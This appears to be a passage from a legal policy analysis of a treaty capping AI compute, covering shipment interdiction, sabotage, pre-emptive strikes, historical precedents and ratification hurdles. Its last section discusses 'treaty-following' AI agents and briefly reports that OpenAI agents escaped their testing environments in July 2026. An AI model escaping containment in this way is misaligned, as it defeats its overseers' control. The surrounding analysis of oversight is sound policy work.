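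President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative the following year. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, promising to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials where their laws and international law allow. It is a political commitment and creates no new right to board ships. The United States has therefore made agreements with 11 flag states, including Panama and Liberia, to get boarding permission quickly. Under the agreement with Liberia, a request that goes unanswered for two hours counts as approved.

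The governments could write similar agreements for AI chips without changing the law of the sea, but the existing ones would not cover a cargo bound for an ordinary commercial data centre. New agreements might not lead to many seizures, because chips are valuable enough to send by air. The servers in Lui's alleged order cost about $280,000 each, which makes air freight affordable. A state can search an aircraft that lands at its airports or refuse it passage through its airspace, but it has no general right to force down a foreign airliner over the ocean. Customs officers at stopovers are therefore more useful than navies. In the Super Micro case, Taiwan had full authority over the servers while they were on its territory, but to use it, Taiwan would have needed someone to tell it what to look for.

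### Sabotage and countermeasures

Article XII of the draft superintelligence agreement allows members to take "Protective Actions" against dangerous AI projects. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes. Outside emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

The law on countermeasures applies to the less violent of these actions. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking its obligations. The UN's International Law Commission set out their limits in 2001. A countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not involve the threat or use of force. The injured state should normally demand compliance first, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

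If a member of the treaty ran a forbidden training run, another member might be able to defend a temporary remote shutdown on this basis, because the owner could switch the chips back on afterwards. Destroying the chips would be much harder to defend. The draft's commentary cites Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and that the United States and Israel reportedly built. But the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to cyber operations by legal experts, describes Stuxnet as a use of force.

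Countermeasures are not available against a non-party, because it would normally break no obligation by training a large model. An attacker might instead plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

The International Court of Justice held in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, that a distant peril can count as "imminent" if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary lost because it could not prove that. The draft's case for action rests partly on estimates of around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. That may be a very good reason to want a treaty, but it is far from certain and inevitable. On the usual view, necessity also does not excuse the use of armed force.

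### Self-defence before an attack

Article XII bases military strikes on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft's rationale is that the scale and speed of the threat may require states to act before superintelligence exists. A member could strike any country, party or not, on "credible evidence" that someone there was developing superintelligence or was about to start. The attacker would have to act proportionately, minimise harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat had ended. It would not need prior approval, but the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, would review the strike afterwards.

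The commentary also cites Chapter VII as an example of international law codifying states' freedom to protect themselves. Apart from Article 51, however, Chapter VII gives powers to the Security Council, and those powers do not entitle a member to bomb a data centre on its own judgment.

Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for the gravest uses of force and held that even arming rebels did not amount to one. A superintelligent system might attack people, but the company training it may not intend that, and its government may not know about the project.

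Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, said Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test but maintained that it had met it. The threat from a data centre that might produce a dangerous model in a year's time would fall far short of this test.

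Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad is a much better comparison than the *Caroline*. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, before it began operating. Israel argued that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons and that bombing it once it was running would spread radiation over the city, so this was the last chance to act safely. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel.

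Defenders of Article XII could point out that Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted inspections, as the Council noted. A government hiding a forbidden cluster would get less sympathy. Reactions were also milder in 2007, when Israel bombed a suspected secret reactor in Syria. Few governments protested, and the Council did not condemn the strike. But silence about one strike is weak evidence of a new legal rule, especially since Syria denied having a reactor.

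Their main reply is that Webster's test assumes a state can see an attack coming and survive the first part of it. If superintelligence could disable every defence within days, the last chance to stop it might come while it was still being trained, and a rule that required states to wait would make self-defence pointless. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that imminence should depend partly on the likely scale of an attack and on whether there would be another opportunity to prevent it. The British and American governments have endorsed similar tests.

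Bethlehem's test still requires that somebody be preparing an attack, and Article XII would need to remove that requirement as well. The argument from speed is also weaker for training than for what might come afterwards. The draft sets its limit below the level at which its authors expect models to be dangerous. The cluster of 10,000 H100s that could pass that limit in 28 hours would need about 23 days to match the computing used to train GPT-4. That is long enough to call a Security Council meeting, although a permanent member might still veto action.

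Evidence would be a problem too. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and a data centre is harder to assess from outside than a missile site. The paper replies that world leaders who understood the danger would act anyway, so it is better to write down when force is acceptable and require the attacker to explain itself publicly. Such rules might well make strikes among members rarer and more careful, but they would not make them lawful under the Charter.

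Members might try to solve this by consenting in advance to strikes on their own territory. Consent can make a foreign military operation lawful, but lawyers doubt that a government can consent years ahead to an attack it opposes when the time comes. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Charter's ban on force would also prevail over any conflicting term in the treaty.

A non-party would not have consented to the treaty, so the members' promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as an act of aggression would not bind it. A large enough strike on a data centre in its territory would be an armed attack, and the non-party could then invoke Article 51 itself.

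## What states have conceded before and what legal changes would be needed

A limit on compute would last only if governments accepted it in advance. Governments have sometimes let an international body control the supply of a valuable or dangerous good, and their reasons for agreeing or refusing help show what they might accept for AI chips.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission, proposed putting atomic energy under an International Atomic Development Authority. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) would have given this authority control of the world's uranium and thorium. The authority would have managed every plant that could make dangerous quantities of fissile material, and owned what the plants produced. Only the authority could have done research on atomic explosives, and others would have needed its licence for less dangerous atomic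 work.

International ownership would have made inspection simpler. Only the authority could lawfully have run a dangerous plant, so any such plant in other hands would have been illegal, whatever its owner intended. The draft superintelligence agreement leaves chips with their owners, so its inspectors would have to check how each large cluster was being used.

Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland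 abstaining. The Soviet delegate argued that abolishing the veto would violate the UN Charter, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

The Soviet Union did not reject inspection altogether. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. He probably did not expect it to lead to an agreement. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

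China could easily raise Molotov's complaint against a cap on AI chips. If the cap froze ownership as it stood at the end of 2025, Chinese companies would keep just over 5% of the world's AI compute.

### Steel quotas in Europe

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951. Its High Authority could give orders directly to companies. Article 58 of the founding treaty, in a translation from the research centre CVCE (1997), let the High Authority set production quotas if falling demand caused a "manifest crisis" and the Council of national ministers agreed. The High Authority could fine a company up to the value of its excess production.

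Article 59 of the European Coal and Steel Community treaty, which dealt with shortages, had a default rule worth considering for a treaty on chips. The ministers could decide unanimously how to allocate scarce coal or steel. If they failed to agree, the High Authority divided the supply among the member states according to their consumption and exports, regardless of where the mines and mills were. Deadlock therefore increased the High Authority's power. Under the same rule for chips, Taiwan would get no priority for hosting TSMC's factories.

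By the late 1950s Europe had too much coal, and the High Authority tried for the first time to use its quota power by declaring a manifest crisis. The ministers refused on 14 May 1959. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* explains that France objected to identical measures for countries in different economic situations, while Germany feared a centrally controlled economy. The High Authority had to settle for recommendations and aid to individual countries.

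Governments agreed to quotas for steel in October 1980, when demand had fallen and manufacturing costs were rising. By then the European Commission had taken over the High Authority's powers. It gave each company a quota based on its past output. The aim was to cut crude steel production in the last quarter of 1980 by 14.2% from a year earlier, according to Hansard (1980). Companies had to report their production, and a new inspectorate checked the figures. Hansard (1983) lists 23 cases of companies fined for exceeding their quotas in the first five quarters. The quotas lasted until 1988, and the European Coal and Steel Community treaty expired in 2002.

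The steel quotas are the best precedent for an international body limiting how much factories make. But they were meant to rescue the industry from low prices, so steel companies had something to gain from them. A chipmaker that can sell everything it produces would gain much less from a cap.

### Euratom's control of nuclear fuel

The same six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957. Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives Euratom's Supply Agency first claim on nuclear materials produced in member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, including for imports. If the agency cannot meet every order, it normally divides the supply in proportion to the orders.

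France had pushed hard for this monopoly, arguing that it would guarantee equal access. But according to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, France mainly wanted to stop Germany from developing an independent nuclear industry and to secure cheap fuel for French plants. Germany resisted, and the governments compromised. Users may buy directly from abroad if the European Commission finds that the agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time or at a reasonable price. Euratom owns only "special" fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

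Even that ownership has little practical effect. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, companies have an unlimited right to use the material, provided they follow safeguards and the other treaty rules. They also keep any gain and bear any loss in its value. The treaty exempts materials in military use from safeguards, and so from Euratom's ownership. An international agency that owned AI chips on these terms would know where the civilian ones were, but it could not stop anyone from training a large model on them.

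The power over contracts has had more effect. In November 1993 the German nuclear company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems asked the agency to approve its purchase of 400 tonnes of cheap uranium, probably from Russia. The agency signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from the former Soviet republics, because it wanted to keep Europe's sources diverse. The company argued that the agency had no power to impose such a policy. The *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* rejected that argument, and the EU's courts later upheld the decision. The policy has not ended Europe's reliance on Russia, which delivered 2,346 tonnes of uranium to the EU in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

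France stopped reporting its transactions to the agency in 1965. The treaty envisaged that the Council would confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, and France argued that the rules had lapsed because the Council had done neither. The European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971. According to the summary in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court held that states cannot take back powers they have transferred to the Community unless the treaty expressly says so. A compute treaty would be much stronger if a court could make rulings like this.

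### National limits on narcotics

Drug control is a precedent that covers almost the whole world. According to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*, the system goes back to a 1931 convention under which countries estimated their medical and scientific needs for narcotics each year. More than 180 states, including the United States and China, have joined the present convention, which dates from 1961.

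Each party sends annual estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, whose 13 members are supposed to be independent experts. The estimates cover the amounts of drugs the country will consume, turn into other drugs or keep in stock. The amended convention forbids countries to exceed their estimates (United Nations, 1975). The Board can query an estimate and publish its own figure, but it needs the government's consent to change the estimate itself.

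The Board also asks non-parties for estimates, and sets a figure itself for any state that does not supply one. This creates no duty for a country that has not joined. But if shipments to a country exceed its total, the Board notifies the exporters. Parties must stop exporting that drug to the country for the rest of the year, unless its estimate is revised or there is an urgent medical need.

A treaty on chips could work much the same way. A board would publish an annual limit in H100-equivalents for every country, and the producing states would promise not to exceed it. The limit would affect Brazil even if Brazil did not join or admit inspectors. However, there is no agreed way to calculate how much computing power Brazil needs, whereas doctors can estimate how much morphine a country's hospitals need. Drug control also gives poorer countries reason to distrust such a treaty. They consume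 very little of the world's medical morphine, partly because of strict national rules intended to prevent abuse.

The Board can also impose a stronger sanction, which is to recommend that all parties stop trading drugs with a country. Nine of its 13 members must agree, and the country must be seriously endangering the convention's aims after other steps have failed. The Board appears never to have made such a recommendation, and parties could lawfully ignore one. The Board also cannot inspect a country without permission. It can only propose a government study of the problem and offer experts to help.

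### Crisis orders under the EU Chips Act

The EU Chips Act of 2023 lets an international organisation, the EU, tell some chip factories what to make. If a serious shortage threatens critical sectors such as health care or energy, the Council can declare a crisis by qualified majority for up to 12 months. The European Commission can then demand information about companies' production and order certain factories, mainly ones with special status or public subsidies under the Act, to fill orders for critical sectors before their other contracts. Companies that refuse face daily penalties.

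The Council did not declare a crisis under the EU Chips Act when carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips in autumn 2025. The Commission planned to revise the Act in 2026. In its 2023 form, the Act allows the EU to speed up production of chips that Europe needs, but not to cap production of chips considered dangerous. It also does not apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

### Why governments agreed

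The steel quotas, Euratom and the drug convention all brought benefits as well as restrictions. Steelmakers got better prices, nuclear companies got equal access to fuel, and governments got a reliable supply of medicines. All three systems also controlled goods that officials could weigh or count, and relied on companies that already kept records.

The coal and steel treaty, Euratom and the drug convention did not try to settle a military rivalry. The first two bound countries that were becoming allies, and Euratom exempted military materials. The drug convention bars the Board from questioning statistics on drugs that governments need for "special purposes", which include supplying their armed forces. The Baruch Plan, which did try to control a decisive weapon between rivals, failed.

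That suggests states would be reluctant to accept a cap on all AI chips, which would have to cover military clusters too. They seem more likely to accept a register of civilian data centres, or national limits that chip exporters enforce, especially if either came with guaranteed access to computing power.

### Five routes to wider powers

Governments that wanted an international body to control compute could change an existing treaty, write a new one or coordinate their own laws.

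| Route | What it requires | Whom it binds | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the UN Charter | Votes of two-thirds of UN members, then ratification by two-thirds (129 of 193), including all five permanent members | Every UN member | 20 to 30 months for each of three rounds of amendments |
| Amend the IAEA Statute | Two-thirds of votes in the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | Every member that stays | 16 months to five years for three early changes; one approved in 1999 is still pending |
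| Write a new treaty | Whatever its text requires | States that ratify it | Two months to four years for some arms treaties; the test-ban treaty is unfinished after 30 years |
| Write a framework convention, then protocols | Separate ratification of each | States that ratify each one | Under four years from the ozone convention to a protocol in force |
| Pass parallel national laws | Ordinary legislation or regulation in each country | People and companies under each country's authority | Sometimes weeks |

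Article 108 makes the UN Charter very hard to amend, but permanent members have ratified a change they did not initially support. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four had ratified the change by August 1965. That amendment gave developing countries more seats and left the veto intact. Every later amendment also concerned numbers of seats or votes. Creating a standing UN regulator with power over American and Chinese data centres would require a far greater concession from the permanent members.

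The IAEA's record suggests that amendments get harder as membership grows. Its members enlarged the Board of Governors three times between 1961 and 1989, and each enlargement took longer to come into force than the last. An amendment giving the agency authority over computing would be much more controversial than the 1999 enlargement, which stalled.

The drafters of a new treaty can choose how many ratifications it needs to take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 and came into force in April 1997, a little over four years after states began to sign it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, chosen because they had nuclear reactors. It is still not in force because nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation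 already runs hundreds of monitoring stations, but it cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

The UN atomic commission's 1946 control system would likewise have begun only after every country whose participation was necessary had ratified, according to a telegram published by the Wilson Center (1946). A compute treaty that required ratification by the United States, China, South Korea and the Netherlands would let any of them delay it indefinitely. Without such a rule, the treaty might take effect without its most important members. One compromise is to apply parts of a treaty provisionally before ratification, as governments did with the GATT for almost half a century.

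A small group of states can reach an agreement quickly when it requires little of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1963, and it was in force by October. They had dropped a proposed ban on underground tests, which would have required them to agree on inspections.

Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, expects a small group of states to agree on AI more easily than the whole world, but warns that other states may not see the result as legitimate. Baker suggests that the group should promise from the start to work towards a global treaty and let any state join that accepts the controls. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar promise in a 1990 agreement on chemical weapons, three years before the worldwide convention.

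A framework convention would suit technical limits better than Singapore's comparison with climate change suggests. Members of the Montreal Protocol to the 1985 ozone convention can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limit binds every member after about six months, without another ratification. A compute protocol could use the same procedure to lower its training threshold as algorithms improve. Adding a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research, would still require each state's consent.

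Parallel national laws, like the export controls that chip-producing states already coordinate, are the fastest route and the easiest to reverse. No international official would have power over a company unless one of those laws granted that power.

### Consent, searches and compensation in the United States

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997, but rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48 two years later. Congress can instead approve some agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the WTO agreements in 1994. A president can also coordinate export controls with allies under existing law. But a federal statute bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American armed forces or armaments without a treaty or new legislation.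 A cap on the Pentagon's AI clusters would probably need one or the other.

After ratifying a treaty, a state often still has to pass a law to carry it out. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that Texas could ignore a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because the treaties behind the judgment were not directly enforceable in American courts. Congress would have to pass a law before prosecutors could charge anyone with conducting a training run that a treaty prohibited. It took Congress 18 months after ratification to pass the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

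The Supreme Court limited that law in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond with using a chemical weapon after she spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn to her thumb. The Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly said that the law covered such a local crime. Three justices would have held that the Constitution did not allow the law to cover it.

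*Bond v. United States* is only a small obstacle to regulating data centres, since Congress can regulate interstate commerce without relying on a treaty. The case matters more for small clusters, so if Congress wanted to make it a federal crime to keep 17 H100s in a university basement without permission, it should say so explicitly in the statute.

Inspections raise a bigger problem because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required the government to get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection if the owner refused entry. For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A judge might not find probable cause if the evidence against a data centre came from a foreign spy agency that refused to reveal its source. The draft superintelligence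 agreement would also give the government only 24 hours to persuade the judge.

Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries, including mining and firearms sales, and refused to add hotels. Congress could try to create a fifth by licensing large data centres and making inspections a condition of the licence.

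Monitoring devices on chips would raise similar questions. Bernabei and colleagues cite the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the courts settled whether it could compel the company to help. Bernabei and colleagues recommend that devices on chips collect only what inspectors need, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data.

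The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A federal raisin programme that the Supreme Court ruled on in 2015 is a close parallel to chip controls. To keep prices up, the programme required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, and the Court held that this was a taking that required compensation. The draft agreement puts the 2025 price of an H100 at about $31,000, so seizing 100,000 of them would cost roughly $3.1 billion, less any loss in their value since then. Limiting how many new chips Nvidia may sell would cost the government much less, because courts seldom order compensation when the government restricts a business without taking its property.

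American courts might also refuse to apply limits that an international body changed after the United States joined the treaty. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that it could not enforce a decision by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide. The judges worried about letting an international body make American law without Congress. Congress could avoid this problem by directing an American agency to adopt the treaty body's new thresholds unless the agency or Congress rejects them.

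### Ratification in the European Union and China

The EU has exclusive power over common trade policy, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 1995 that this includes exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU could therefore probably join a treaty limited to chip exports without each of its 27 member states ratifying it. The European Parliament would have to consent, and the Council could normally approve by qualified majority.

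A broader treaty would take longer. Because national security remains each member state's responsibility, a treaty that allowed inspections of military clusters would almost certainly need every EU member to ratify it. Ratification can be slow. For example, most of the EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 2017, but around ten members had not ratified it eight years later.

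EU law also limits how far the EU can hand its powers to another body. The rule comes from a 1958 case about scrap metal, in which the Court of Justice held that the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community could delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion to make policy. In 2014 the Court upheld an EU agency's power to ban some financial trades in emergencies, because the law set detailed conditions and judges could review the decisions. Neither case involved a treaty body, but the Court would probably have similar concerns about one. A body that lowered a training limit according to a published formula would be easier to defend than a Director-General who could change the limit for thirty days on their own judgment, with no appeal to a court.

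China's cabinet, the State Council, reviews important treaties and submits them to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. If a majority of the committee approves a treaty, the president ratifies it. This can be quick when the leadership wants the treaty. The committee approved the agreement creating WAICO less than four months after China signed it. But China still has not ratified the test-ban treaty, which it signed in 1996.

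China would also need to change or work around some of its laws. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. Inspectors might need such approval to see a data centre's records, unless the treaty or a new law gave it in advance. Under the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, carrying out a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. Chinese officials could cite that provision to refuse an inspection, although it would not excuse a breach of the treaty under international law.

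### AI agents that follow treaties

Most of these legal changes aim to make a government's promises believable to its rivals. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building part of the promise into AI systems. A treaty-following agent would obey its government's instructions but refuse any that required it to break a designated treaty. Two governments could agree, for example, that their agents would not attack each other's power grids.

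The article covers only agents that governments use. It argues that these agents would not need legal personality and that states should accept responsibility for their agents' actions. The agents could interpret a treaty under the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or governments could write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle disputes.

If this worked, it could replace some intrusive monitoring. China would not have to read every instruction the American government gave its agents if it could be sure the agents would refuse forbidden ones. An agent that handled export licences could also refuse to approve a shipment above a country's treaty limit.

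Governments would still have to negotiate and ratify the treaty, and pass laws to enforce it against companies and people. They would also need a way to check that a rival's agents were treaty-following and that it was not secretly running others. That would probably mean inspecting data centres, which the proposal is meant to reduce. An agent's refusal also could not stop an engineer from starting a forbidden training run by hand. The technique is unproven too, and OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments as recently as July 2026. For now, a government would be unwise to give up an inspection right in exchange for a rival's promise that its AI will obey the treaty.
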